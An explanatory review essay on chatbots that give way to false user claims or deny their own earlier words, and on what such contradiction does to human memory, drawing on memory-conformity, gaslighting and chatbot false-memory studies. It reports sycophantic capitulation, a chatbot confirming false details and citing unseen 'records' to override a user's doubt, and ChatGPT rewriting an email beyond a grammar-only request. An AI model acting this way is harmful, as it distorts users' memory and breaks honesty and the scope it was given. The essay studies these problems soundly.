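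When models changed an answer, they did so at the first objection about 80% of the time. This figure excludes answers they never changed. News accounts disagree on how many models eventually confirmed false statements. Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, writes that all of them did, while Global Issues reports that only some did.

These results are hard to apply to a particular chatbot because, as Illingworth (2026) notes in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, the report names only two of the 15 models and gives no separate results for any of them. Illingworth then tried the same kinds of pressure in 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using three false claims about the climate. None of the three changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini never changed their answers, but the free version of ChatGPT stopped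 calling the claim false in five of its nine conversations, usually after Illingworth claimed to be a climate scientist. The test was small, and it may have used newer models or easier claims than the report did.

Neither test shows whether the models would have denied their first answers. A tester could find out by asking at the end, "What was your first answer to this?" A model that has changed its answer about carbon dioxide should still be able to report what it first wrote. This one extra turn would make almost any test of capitulation a test of denial as well.

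### Could training against capitulation cause denials?

Training models to resist users who are wrong might also make them more likely to reject users who are right about the conversation. This is an inference, and none of the studies discussed here tests it.

If training raised a model's criterion (*c*) without improving its discrimination (*d′*), a benchmark with only false claims would show steady improvement while the model denied more of what it had said. Model A accepts 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones. If training moves *c* from −0.77 to 0 and leaves *d′* at 1.03, the model accepts about 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Its accuracy rises from 65% to 70%, but its denial rate also rises, from 10% to 30%. If training raises *c* to +0.77, the result is model B, which falsely agrees only 10% of the time but denies 60% of what it said.

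Dong and colleagues show that training can have this kind of effect. They changed the internal activity of four models to make them readier to act, then trained the original models to imitate the altered ones. This shifted the criterion, with no significant change in the models' ability to tell when action was warranted. The shift was deliberate, and the study tested decisions about when to act, not claims about a conversation. But the criterion can also differ between ordinary releases. Two versions of Mistral-Small-24B had criteria on opposite sides of neutral despite being the same size, so a developer should repeat the test after each update.

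Training does not have to involve this trade-off. When Dong and colleagues trained models on the correct answers instead, discrimination improved, although the criterion also moved. Training on both true and false claims about a conversation, with the transcript as the answer key, might therefore reduce both denials and false agreement. But resisting a false claim about the climate may have little to do with remembering a conversation, in which case training on one would barely affect the other. A developer could check this for a given model by measuring its hit and false alarm rates before and after the training.

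## How contradiction changes human memory and belief in it

How a model's denial affects the reader is a separate question from how often models deny what they said. Psychologists have studied for decades how people's memories and beliefs change when another person contradicts them, mostly about films, pictures and simple actions. They have found several distinct effects, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

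### How much people remember of a conversation

Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering conversation in group settings*, recorded 60 five-minute conversations. Participants came in groups of three, and in each conversation two talked while the third played computer chess within earshot. The participants then watched a 20-minute video about astrophysics and took a surprise test, which asked them to write down each conversation as fully as they could, including who said what. The researchers divided the conversations into ideas of a few words each and accepted any paraphrase that kept the gist.

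| Role in the conversation | Ideas recalled | Correct about who said a recalled idea |
|---|---|---|
| Said it | 30% | 96.5% |
| Heard it from their partner | 23% | 96.1% |
| Overheard it | 12% | 90.0% |

Within about an hour, people forgot most of what they had heard, but what they recalled was usually right. About 95% of what they wrote, excluding comments and inferences, matched something in the conversation. Only 12% of ideas were recalled by both partners, and 59% were recalled by neither. Memory is worse after a longer delay. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, people recalled 17% of their own contributions and 13% of their partner's after a week.

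These people remembered who said what much better than the participants in Zindulka and colleagues' experiment, who often forgot whether an idea had come from them or from a chatbot. But Zindulka's participants waited a week and had to name a source for every item, while people writing from memory can leave out whatever they are unsure of. A user who remembers a chatbot's statement an hour later is therefore probably right about who made it. That is less certain a week later, or if the user and the chatbot wrote something together.

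A user may also have no memory of the original statement to compare with a denial. People mostly remember the gist. One participant had said "Oh damn" but recalled it as "Oh that's dope", and the researchers counted this as correct. Remembering the gist is enough for most purposes, but not for deciding whether a chatbot called a ticket "refundable" or "refundable until Friday".

### Four effects to keep apart

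*The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust* (Zhang, Otgaar and colleagues, 2025) describes a theory that divides remembering into three steps. A person retrieves a memory, judges whether it is true (partly from what other people say), and decides what to report. A contradiction can interfere with any of these steps, so a changed answer does not prove that the memory has changed.

Take the tenant whose chatbot wrote "two months' notice" and later disputed it. The dispute could affect the tenant in four ways:

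| Effect | What the tenant might say afterwards |
|---|---|
| Adopting a false detail | "It told me one month." |
| Dropping a true detail | "It told me to keep a copy of my email", with no mention of the notice period |
| Losing belief in a memory | "I can still picture it saying two months, but I must be wrong." |
| Distrusting memory in general | "I can't rely on my memory of these chats." |

### Adopting a false detail

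The *misinformation effect* is the best established of the four. In a typical experiment, people watch an event, receive a false detail about it, and then take a memory test. Some of them report the false detail as something they saw. Hundreds of studies have replicated this, according to *Self-delivered misinformation* (Stille, Norin and Sikström, 2017). The effect is stronger when the source seems knowledgeable or unbiased, and when the false detail arrives long after the event and shortly before the test. A chatbot's false account of last week's chat should therefore be more likely to distort a user's memory than a false account of its previous message.

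*Memory conformity* occurs when people adopt a false detail from someone with whom they compare accounts. The best-known figure comes from an experiment by Gabbert and colleagues. *Recounting a Common Experience* (Vredeveldt and van Koppen, 2018) reports that 71% of witnesses who had talked to another witness mentioned details that were not in the event they had watched. This is the share of witnesses who reported such details, not the share of the other person's details that they adopted.

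*Online misinformation can distort witnesses’ memories* (Kękuś, Szpitalak and colleagues, 2024) lists three reasons why people conform: they may want to avoid a disagreement, they may think the other person is more likely to be right, or their own memory may change. The researchers showed the partners in 36 pairs different versions of a silent film about a thieving electrician. The versions differed in eight details, such as whether his cap was red or black. The partners discussed four of these details over a video call, unaware that they had seen different films. Each then took a test alone, which makes avoiding a disagreement a less important reason to conform. They gave fewer correct answers about the details they had discussed than about the others.

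Participants who let a partner's error pass usually got that detail wrong in the later test, while those who questioned it usually got it right. This does not prove that objecting protects memory, because someone who clearly remembers a red cap is more likely to object. But the result fits a principle, described by Stille and colleagues, that false information affects people more when they do not notice that it conflicts with what they remember.

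If the same is true of chatbots, an open denial may do less harm to memory than a misstatement made in passing. The tenant would at least notice a conflict on reading "I never said two months", but could miss it on reading "As I said, one month's notice is enough".

Some researchers have tried to implant memories of entire childhood events, such as getting lost in a shopping mall. About 30% of participants typically report the invented event after several suggestive interviews, according to *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* (Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues, 2023). Critics who have reanalysed such studies argue that full false memories are rarer, because people can accept that an event happened, or speculate about it, without remembering it. Most disputes with chatbots concern a sentence rather than a childhood event, so neither the 30% figure nor the criticism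 applies to them directly. But in any study that counts changed answers, participants may likewise have accepted a new version of events without remembering it.

### Accepting an altered version of one's own words

Models also misreport what the user said. Stille and colleagues tested something similar by secretly changing people's testimony. The 54 participants watched a short film of a kidnapping and marked on a line how far they agreed with 20 statements, such as "The older man wears glasses". An experimenter then used hidden stickers to change three of each person's answers. A second experimenter read the answers back and asked the participants to explain them.

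Participants accepted 39% of the altered answers as their own and justified them, an effect psychologists call *choice blindness*. The participants corrected the other 61%, usually assuming that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the line. One said, "I was sloppy when I filled this out. I'm sorry!" Only eight of the 54 ever suspected that someone had changed their answers. The alteration had some influence even on the corrections, 64% of which ended up closer to the altered answer than the original had been.

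The participants then answered questions about the film itself. When they had accepted an altered answer, their new answer moved towards the alteration 68% of the time. They changed only 19% of the answers that nobody had altered.

The difference is large, but the alteration may not explain all of it. People who remember a detail poorly are more likely both to accept a false answer about it and to change their minds later. The second questionnaire also came immediately after the discussion, so some participants may have wanted to be consistent with what they had just defended. Stille and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish a lasting change in memory.

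Choice blindness is also much rarer in some other settings. Among studies that Stille and colleagues review, people accepted a swapped face in 41% of cases after a brief meeting with a stranger, but in at most 6% after watching a filmed crime. People accepted 10% of altered answers about their own past misbehaviour. So the 39% is not a general rate at which people accept false versions of their own words. A chatbot user can also usually scroll up to check. But the apologies suggest that if a model writes "One month was your figure", some users may blame themselves for a message they never sent.

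### When someone denies that a real event happened

A model that says "I never said that" is denying a true detail rather than supplying a false one. Otgaar and colleagues note that researchers have studied this kind of suggestion much less, with conflicting results.

In one early study, researchers touched children aged four and ten, for example on the shoulder, and later told them they had not been touched. This denial did not make the children significantly more likely to leave the touch out of their accounts. In another study, children took three pieces of clothing off a puppet. An experimenter secretly put one piece back and told the children they had removed only two. A significant minority then reported removing two.

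In more recent research, adults watched a video about a child kidnapping and then encountered suggestions that certain things in it had not happened. A single suggestion had no effect, but repeated suggestions led people to leave out details they had seen. This gives users another reason to stop arguing and check the transcript, since further argument can bring more denials.

People may also stop reporting a memory when another apparent witness denies it. *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* (Clark, Nash and colleagues, 2012) cites research in which the experimenters' accomplice denied details that participants remembered. The participants were often far less likely to report those details afterwards, even in private. But other researchers found that denials had no effect, so one successful experiment is weak evidence of how often a chatbot's denial would work.

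People can leave an event out of their account without having forgotten it. Otgaar and colleagues found no support for the idea that a denial erases children's memories. They think it more likely that people stop believing the event happened, or simply do not report it.

Giving in to a denial might itself weaken a user's memory of the conversation. In experiments that Otgaar and colleagues review, researchers told people to deny having seen certain details of a video. A week later, these people tended to forget that they had talked about the details, although they usually remembered the details themselves. In another study, people who had made false denials were also more easily misled about what they had said in the interview. Participants in these studies lied on instruction, whereas a user who writes "You're right, I must have misread it" may be sincere. Still, the denials impaired memory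 of the conversation more than memory of the video, and a user in a dispute with a chatbot needs to remember the conversation.

### Remembering something without believing it

In *Disowned recollections*, Mazzoni, Clark and Nash (2014) measured memory and belief separately. Each of their 24 participants copied 28 simple actions, such as saluting or rubbing the table. Two days later, the participants watched genuine video clips of the session. They rated, from 1 to 8, how well they remembered performing various actions and how strongly they believed they had performed them. A few hours later, the researchers falsely told them that two of the clips were fakes and that they had never performed those actions. The participants then rated the actions again.

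In 2% of cases before the false claim, participants rated their memory of a disputed action at least two points higher than their belief that it had happened. After the claim, the share rose to 29%, compared with 10% for real actions that nobody had disputed. These memories without belief felt much like ordinary ones. Participants rated 25 qualities of their memories, such as visual detail and a sense of travelling back in time, and none reliably distinguished the memories they believed from those they did not.

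The paper's conclusion that the denial undermined belief but not memory is slightly too strong. Participants believed significantly less in the disputed actions than in the undisputed ones, while their memory ratings did not differ significantly. But the gap in memory was still about half as large as the gap in belief (0.27 against 0.52 in standardised terms), and with only 24 participants, a real drop in memory could easily have gone undetected.

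The conditions also made the denial easier to believe. The actions were trivial, the researchers seemed to know exactly what had happened, and the false story about faked clips gave participants a plausible reason for remembering something that had not happened. A chatbot user can check a denial against a transcript, but one who has no transcript and assumes that the chatbot can see the whole conversation is closer to these participants' position.

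Clark and colleagues ran the reverse experiment. They used doctored videos to convince 20 people that they had performed actions they had not, and then told them the truth. On average, belief in the fake actions fell from 5.9 to 2.6, while memory of them fell only from 5.8 to 3.7. Similarly, a user who accepts a chatbot's false account and then reads the transcript might still seem to remember the false version, despite knowing what the chatbot had really written.

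Such memories also occur outside the laboratory. In a survey that Mazzoni and colleagues cite, more than a fifth of over 1,500 adults reported a vivid memory of an event they no longer believed had happened. The most common reason was that someone had told them it hadn't. In-Mind's *Can you nonbelieve it* notes the objection that asking people directly for such a memory may inflate the figure. When other researchers asked people to recall events from different ages and rate each one, only 3% to 6% of the events were remembered but not believed. The survey counted people with at least one such memory, not events, so the two figures are compatible.

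### Doubting one's memory in general

A person can stop trusting one memory and still trust the rest. *Memory distrust* is a wider doubt about how well one's memory works. Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment with 622 people in which they tried to create this doubt with false feedback.

Participants looked at 40 pictures and returned the next day for a memory test. The researchers then told one group that they often claimed to recognise pictures they had never seen, and another group that they often failed to recognise pictures they had seen. The control group received no feedback. Everyone then took a second test, with a $3 bonus for the most accurate 10%.

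The feedback shifted the response criterion, the amount of evidence people needed before they said that they had seen a picture. The last two columns of the table are not results from the study. They show what each criterion would mean for someone with a *d′* of 1.5:

| Feedback | Criterion (*c*) | Old pictures recognised | New pictures wrongly recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 72% | 18% |
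| "You remember things that did not happen" | 0.40 | 64% | 13% |
| "You forget things that did happen" | −0.15 | 82% | 27% |

The two kinds of feedback had opposite effects. If feedback from chatbots works similarly, a user who keeps reading "I never said that" might become less willing to claim that the chatbot said something, even when it did. A user who keeps reading "You've forgotten, but I did tell you" might become too ready to agree.

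But the participants barely reported more distrust of their memories. On a ten-point scale, each kind of feedback raised the relevant kind of distrust by about half a point over the control group, much less than the 1.6 points the researchers had set as the minimum for an adequate manipulation. People's distrust also didn't predict their criterion. They may have started answering "no" whenever they were unsure in order to win the bonus. The question about distrust was also very general, so it may have missed doubts about this particular test. Either way, someone can become more cautious about a memory without concluding that their memory is bad.

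Zhang and colleagues excluded 28 people who questioned the feedback, including anyone who mentioned gaslighting. The results therefore describe people who accepted what the researchers told them, and may overstate the effect on suspicious users.

It is also unclear whether distrusting their own memories makes people easier to mislead. *Memory distrust and imagination inflation* cites research by van Bergen and colleagues in which people who distrusted their memories were more likely to accept misinformation. But such people may have worse memories to begin with. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Dudek and Polczyk that raised participants' distrust of their memories but did not make them more susceptible to misinformation.

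Learning how well someone else did may not be enough to change what people report. *Computer Mediated Social Comparative Feedback Does Not Affect Metacognitive Regulation* tested this by showing participants a high score, a low score or no score from another witness to a filmed crime. The scores did not affect how participants regulated their memory reports.

### Gaslighting between people

Memory experiments usually involve strangers and last a few days at most, while gaslighting often happens in close relationships and over a much longer time. In *A Theoretical Framework for Studying the Phenomenon of Gaslighting* (2025), Klein, Wood and Bartz propose a theory of how gaslighting works. Klein hopes future research will test its parts.

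The theory treats gaslighting as a form of learning. People constantly predict what will happen and adjust their expectations when they are wrong. They also rely on those close to them for their sense of what is real. According to McGill University's *Researchers delve into how gaslighting works* (2025), the process begins when a trusted person behaves in a surprising way. The gaslighter then blames the target's surprise on a poor grip on reality. After many repetitions, the target comes to believe this. In Klein's view, gaslighting could happen to anyone who trusts the wrong person, even someone with no particular weakness.

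If the theory is right, a single denial by a chatbot lacks most of what gaslighting requires. It may surprise the user, but "I did not say that" doesn't imply that they are generally unreliable. Repeated denials from a trusted companion chatbot, with remarks such as "You often misremember our chats", would come much closer to gaslighting. The theory's account of learning doesn't require the gaslighter to intend harm, although the paper's abstract defines gaslighting as manipulation.

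Victims often describe the effects the theory predicts. *Defining Gaslighting in Gender-Based Violence*, a systematic review, found 33 records mentioning doubts about memory and 54 mentioning doubts about perception or reality. These are counts of publications, so they do not measure how many victims have such doubts or how accurate victims' memories are.

Darke, Paterson and van Golde directly tested the effect of contradiction on memory in an experiment published in *Memory* in 2025. One partner pressed the other to accept a different version of an event they had both experienced. According to Manhattan Mental Health Counseling's *Why Trauma Recovery Feels Like a War for Your Past*, pressure from close partners made people accept more false information and feel less confident in their recall, but their self-esteem and mood did not change in the way that a simple theory of gaslighting would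 predict.

This is a clinic's summary, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size. Darke's doctoral thesis from the same year, *Gaslighting*, concludes more broadly that challenges from a partner can affect recall, confidence, wellbeing and how people see themselves. The two accounts agree on recall and confidence, but the effect on wellbeing appears to be more complicated.

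The experiment resembles a real relationship more closely than a test with strangers does, but this also makes its results harder to apply to people who use a chatbot only as a tool.

### When it makes sense to give way

Wheeler, Allan and colleagues (2013) argue in *Explicit Mentalizing Mechanisms and Their Adaptive Role in Memory Conformity* that conforming to another person's memory is often a sensible way to learn from them, although eyewitness research treats it as a problem because courts need independent testimony. In their earlier work, people who had seen pictures only briefly relied more on a partner's memory, but only if they believed the partner had seen the pictures for longer.

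A chatbot with the whole conversation in its context window resembles that better-informed partner. Suppose a user and a chatbot each try to recall which of two figures the chatbot gave, and the user is right 80% of the time and the chatbot 95% (these numbers are invented). If their errors are independent, only the user is right in 4% of cases, and only the chatbot is right in 19%. When they disagree, the chatbot is therefore right 83% of the time (19 of 23), so the user should usually give way.

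Now suppose that compaction has removed the figure and the chatbot is guessing, so it is right half the time. When the two disagree, the user is right in 80% of cases, so deferring to the chatbot is usually a mistake. But the chatbot may sound just as confident as before, so the user can't easily tell whether it still has the record.

People also defer to others for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Wheeler and colleagues had 102 students exchange opinions with two partners. The students believed the partners were real people, but the partners' answers came from a computer. One partner agreed with the student on 75% of the issues, and the other disagreed on 75%. The students then saw the partners' answers to questions about pictures of household scenes before giving their own. Both partners were right equally often.

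When the partners disagreed about a picture, students answered correctly 76.6% of the time if the like-minded partner was right and 70.1% if the other partner was. The students gave the like-minded partner's memory slightly more weight without good reason. When both partners were wrong, accuracy fell to 57.3%. Wheeler and colleagues suggest that favouring like-minded people can be useful because it builds trust and cooperation. The same tendency could lead users of a flattering chatbot to trust its account of a conversation more than they should.

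Comparing accounts can also improve them. Vredeveldt and van Koppen had 75 pairs of witnesses watch a short clip of a car chasing two people, then interviewed everyone three times. The first and last interviews were individual. In the second, some pairs answered together and made fewer errors than pairs who answered separately. They also reported fewer correct details, but the difference disappeared when the researchers also counted the details each person had given in the first interview.

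Vredeveldt and van Koppen therefore recommend interviewing witnesses first separately and then together. A user whose transcript is missing can similarly write down what they remember, and how sure they are, before asking the chatbot for its version.

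## Testing what chatbots do to users' memory

In most of the memory research described so far, the misleading information came from another person. Since 2024, a handful of experiments have used a chatbot instead. The chatbot distorted people's memories in some of these experiments and helped people remember more in one.

### A chatbot that confirms false details

The best-known of these experiments simulates a police interview. For *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery at a shop. Participants could not pause the video. They then played Pac-Man for a few minutes to let some time pass.

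Next, 150 of the participants answered 25 yes/no questions about the robbery, five of which contained a false detail. One of these was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. Fifty people answered in an online form, 50 answered a chatbot that only asked one question after another, and 50 talked to a GPT-4 chatbot that commented on each answer. The remaining 50 participants, the control group, skipped this step.

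Chan and colleagues instructed the GPT-4 chatbot to confirm answers that were correct or that accepted a false detail. When someone answered yes to the question about the camera, the chatbot said this was correct and repeated that the robbers had dropped off a car. It added that the camera had probably filmed the car, and praised the person's attention to detail.

Everyone then took a memory test, answering each question on a scale from 1 ("definitely no") to 7 ("definitely yes"). Any answer above 4 to a question about one of the five false details counted as a false memory. Participants took the same test again a week later.

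| Questioning before the test | False memories, same day | False memories, a week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot that only asked questions | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that also confirmed answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These percentages are shares of the five false details, not of people. People who talked to the confirming chatbot accepted an average of 1.82 of the five details, or 36.4%. The paper sometimes mistakenly describes this figure as the share of users the chatbot misled.

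The chatbot that only asked questions did not produce significantly more false memories than the online form. The other chatbot's comments on the answers therefore seem to have mattered more than being questioned by a chatbot. But those comments confirmed, repeated and embellished the false detail all at once, so the experiment does not show which of these caused the false memories.

One exchange comes fairly close to a denial. The chatbot asked about "the robber with the tattoo", though no robber had one, and a participant replied that they were not sure there was such a robber. The chatbot answered that this did "not coincide with the records we have" and that few people had noticed the tattoo. In the test, the participant reported having seen it. The chatbot had overcome a justified doubt by citing records the participant could not see. However, this is a single case that Chan and colleagues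 chose as an illustration, and the dispute was about a video rather than anything the chatbot had said earlier.

The paper stresses that the confirming chatbot's effect persisted, since its users had about as many false memories a week later. False memories in the control group almost doubled over that week, though, so the gap between the groups shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16. Nobody had misled the control group in the meantime, but the first test had asked them about the false details, which may have been enough to make those details seem familiar a week later.

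Chan and colleagues also report that the confirming chatbot roughly doubled people's confidence in their false memories, from 0.48 in the control group to 1.02 on a scale from 0 to 3. This measure is hard to interpret. Every false memory scored at least 1, so the average could be 0.48 only if people without false memories counted as 0. A group with more false memories would then score higher even if its members were no more confident in each one. Confidence in correct memories did not differ significantly between the groups.

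The researchers expected age, gender and education to affect how many false memories people formed, but none of them had a significant effect, and neither did people's trust in the AI. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that only trusting users are at risk.

GPT-4 is an old model, but its age matters little for the effect on people, because the instructions determined what it said. Its age matters more for how often a chatbot would behave this way without such instructions, which the experiment did not measure.

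### False claims in a discussion

A chatbot can also mislead people without interrogating them. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article and then took part in one of five conditions. According to *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026), each condition had 36 participants, and the article was about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK. One group only read the article. Two groups also read an AI-written summary of it, and two discussed it with GPT-4o. In each pair, one group received an honest version and the other a version that mixed false points with true ones.

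Participants then had to say whether each of 15 points had appeared in the original article. Ten had, and the other five came from the misinformation. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot accepted the most false points and recognised the fewest real ones.

The evidence on the misleading summary is less clear. The paper's abstract states that the summary increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the increase was too small to rule out chance. According to both, the misleading discussion did more harm. An anonymous blog post, *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, says that participants in the discussion had 2.92 times as many false memories as the control group. The post also says that every participant read all three articles, which contradicts Hedrih's account, so the figure needs checking against the paper.

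In an example from the post, the chatbot was discussing shop security when it mentioned rumours that government grants for small shops were a pretext for surveillance. It then asked for the user's view on balancing security and privacy. A user can answer without considering whether the rumours are true. This fits the finding that people often adopt an error when they let it pass without comment.

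For someone in a dispute with a chatbot, the effect on accurate memories may matter more. Hedrih reports that people who talked to the misleading chatbot were less confident about the article's real points than people who received honest information. Chan and colleagues found no such effect. One possible reason is that participants in *Slip Through the Chat* had to separate what they read in the article from what they read in the chat, and false points in the chat could make this harder for everything they remembered. The test came soon after the discussion, so it does not show whether the loss of confidence lasted.

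Two other experiments suggest that robots and AI-altered images can also influence memory. Chan and colleagues cite one in which a social robot gave people incorrect information before a memory test. Participants adopted 77% of the false words, and the robot was about as influential as a person. The MIT Media Lab describes another in which 200 people looked at images and later saw either the same images or versions altered by AI. AI-generated videos of edited images had the strongest effect, producing 2.05 times as many false recollections as the unedited images. This experiment is more like showing someone a doctored screenshot than having a conversation with them.

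### Whose idea it was

The experiment by Zindulka and colleagues involved no deception. A week after working on problems with and without a chatbot, participants saw the sentences they had submitted and had to say whether the idea behind each one had been their own:

| Who had the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% |
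| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% |

These figures are estimates from a statistical model of the participants' answers. There were two possible answers, so guessing would have given 50%. The 37.7% is well below that, so people did not simply forget. When they had written the sentence themselves, they claimed about 62% of the chatbot's ideas as their own.

The likely reason is that the test showed them the sentence but not the original idea. Someone who recognised their own sentence could easily assume the idea was theirs too. This would also explain why people did better when the idea and the sentence came from the same source.

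The models in the word task made a matching mistake, attributing 62% of the words they had come up with to the other side. If both tendencies carry over to ordinary chats, a model and its user could wrongly agree that the model's idea was the user's, and neither would have a reason to check the transcript. The two experiments are too different to show how often this happens.

Zindulka and colleagues also mixed in solutions that the participants had never seen. People said they remembered working on 27% of these, and the figure was 39% when the solution addressed a problem they had worked on. They made these mistakes even though the solutions were distinctive. One, for example, proposed collecting plastic from the sea with "AquaClean bio-magnetic kelp".

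### When a chatbot helps people remember

*Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025) tested a chatbot that might help the police when no officer is free to talk to witnesses. Ninety people witnessed a staged event. Ten minutes later, a third of them gave a short account to the chatbot, a third gave one to a human interviewer, and a third gave none. A week later, everyone had a detailed interview with a person.

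People who had used the chatbot recalled an average of 56.7 correct details out of 111, compared with 52.5 for those who had talked to an interviewer and 38.2 for those who had done neither. The difference between the chatbot and interviewer groups was not significant. Giving an early account did not make people less accurate. Of what people reported, 88.9% was correct in the chatbot group and 85.2% in the group that gave no early account.

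It is less clear whether people invented fewer details. According to the paper's text, both early interviews reduced the number of invented details, but its table gives averages of 0.87 after the chatbot and 1.63 after the interviewer, both higher than the 0.73 for people who gave no early account.

ChatCharlie asked prepared, neutral questions and did not evaluate the answers. The benefit probably came from recalling the event while it was fresh, which makes a memory more stable. The experiment shows that using a chatbot does not in itself harm memory, but not that people need one to get this benefit, since no group simply wrote down what they remembered. Users might benefit in the same way from noting down what a chatbot said right after an important chat.

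A chatbot may be riskier if it helps people write as well as asking them questions. In *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026), 28 people watched a 36-second video of a robbery and wrote a witness statement with GPT's help. Some used the standard version, and others used a version with instructions based on a protocol for interviewing witnesses. With the instructions, people's sense of how clearly they remembered the event matched their actual recall more closely. With the standard version, people who felt they understood the event clearly were more likely to trust GPT's text, and the group as a whole judged the intruder more harshly. The study was small, and because everyone used GPT, it does not show whether either version was better than writing alone.

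### A rewritten email

The memories tested in these experiments didn't matter much to the participants, but in *I’m an AI expert, so how did I get gaslit by ChatGPT?*, the AI entrepreneur Liu describes a case in which the memories did matter. Liu and his wife had talked to their son's teacher about subjects including his progress in maths, *War and Peace* and the differences between British and American teaching. Liu drafted a follow-up email and asked ChatGPT only to correct the grammar and tighten the language. ChatGPT replied that the draft was "highlighting the wrong details" and rewrote it completely.

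Liu then put off sending the email for several days. His wife at first thought the new version did not reflect their conversation at all. But after she read the whole exchange with ChatGPT, she began to question her own memory too. They discussed it for another two days and started to wonder whether they were misremembering the conversation. In the end, Liu corrected a few mistakes in the original draft and sent that.

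According to Liu, ChatGPT criticised the choice of details and supplied a more conventional account. It did not deny anything it had said or claim that the conversation with the teacher never happened. The story also does not clearly separate doubt about whether the details were worth mentioning from doubt about whether the couple had discussed them. It is an anecdote, and Liu regularly writes about the dangers of AI. Still, it is a believable example of how a confident rewrite can unsettle two people who were there, although they could have resolved the matter by asking the teacher.

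### No experiment has tested a denial

In all these experiments, the chatbot either misled people about something other than the chat or did not mislead them at all. No published experiment appears to have tested users' memory after a chatbot denied its own earlier words. The approved holiday that Liao and colleagues describe is hypothetical, and *CompanionSafe* tests models rather than people.

Chan and colleagues measured how often people accepted a false detail from a chatbot that mostly agreed with them. They did not measure how often people gave up a true detail when the chatbot contradicted them, so it would be wrong to cite the 36.4% as the rate at which users give in when a chatbot denies what it said earlier.

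### An experiment that would test it

Participants could use a chatbot to plan a fictional move. The chatbot writes, "Your lease requires two months' notice." Participants then work on something else for 20 minutes. When they return, the earlier messages are hidden, and they send a message the researchers prepared: "You told me my lease requires two months' notice. What should I do first?"

The software randomly selects one of four replies and then gives everyone the same advice about moving:

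| Reply | Wording |
|---|---|
| Confident denial | "I never said that your lease requires two months' notice." |
| Missing passage | "I can't see that part of our conversation, so I can't tell whether I said that." |
| Accurate quotation | "Yes, I wrote: 'Your lease requires two months' notice.'" |
| No comment | Only the advice about moving |

Comparing the denial with no comment shows the denial's overall effect. Comparing it with "I can't see that part" shows whether the false claim does more harm than a lack of confirmation. This second comparison is the most useful for developers, because a model that has lost the passage could give either reply. Quoting the statement shows how much an accurate record helps, although the repetition alone could improve recall.

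The disputed reply should have a fixed wording. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the researchers had GPT-4.5 argue for false answers in live conversations, which is more natural but makes every conversation different. Recent models may also refuse to cooperate. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to argue for conspiracy theories. The model might be equally unwilling to deny its own words.

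After the chat, participants answer questions on a separate form. They should know that the chatbot can't see it, so that they have less reason to avoid contradicting it. The order of the questions matters, because a specific question can remind people of what they failed to recall:

1. **Recall.** "Write down everything the chatbot told you about ending the lease."
2. **Recollection and belief.** "Did the chatbot tell you that the lease requires two months' notice?" The four possible answers combine "I remember this" or "I don't remember this" with "I believe it happened" or "I don't believe it happened".
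3. **Confidence.** "How sure are you that the chatbot did or did not say this, from 0 to 100%?"

The four answers to the second question are based on *Debriefing works* (Greene and Murphy, 2023). They separate recollection from belief, which simply asking "Did it say this?" would not do. If a user's confidence dropped but their other answers stayed the same, the effect would be milder, but it could still make them give in the next time a chatbot denies what it said.

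The form should also ask about a few plausible statements that the chatbot never made. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 150 of the 509 people in the control group (29.5%) reported seeing a label identifying the chatbot as AI, though there had been no label. Almost all of them knew they had been talking to an AI, so some may have inferred that there must have been a label. If a denial also makes people reject the invented statements more often, it has made them more cautious in general, not just less sure about the lease.

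Hiding the earlier messages would limit the results to voice chats, deleted chats and people who do not scroll up to check. A second experiment could leave the messages visible and count how many people look. Another could have participants claim something that the chatbot never said, so that its denial is correct. If people gave up true and false claims equally often, this would show that they cannot tell a correct denial from a wrong one.

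Researchers would also want to know whether the effect lasts. In Chan and colleagues' control group, false memories rose after a first test, so it would be best to test some participants only once, a week later. This requires more participants, because people tested on the first day cannot be counted in the later comparison.

### How many participants it needs

The main result would be the share of people who believe that the chatbot made the statement. Suppose that this is 80% with no comment and 65% after a denial. Both numbers are assumptions, and a small pilot study should check at least the first. By the usual standards, the experiment should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (its *power*) and at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of people needed in each group is then:

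n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² / (p − q)²

In this formula, p and q are the two shares, 0.80 and 0.65, and m is their average, 0.725. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The two terms in the square brackets are 1.24 and 0.52. Squaring their sum gives about 3.10, and dividing that by 0.15² gives 138 people per group, or 552 in all four groups.

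The answer depends heavily on the size of the effect:

| Share who believe it after a denial | Fall from 80% | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 points | 82 |
| 65% | 15 points | 138 |
| 70% | 10 points | 294 |
| 75% | 5 points | 1,094 |

With 50 people per group, as in Chan and colleagues' experiment, researchers could reliably detect only a fall of about 26 points or more. Finding no effect in a study this small would therefore not show that denials are harmless.

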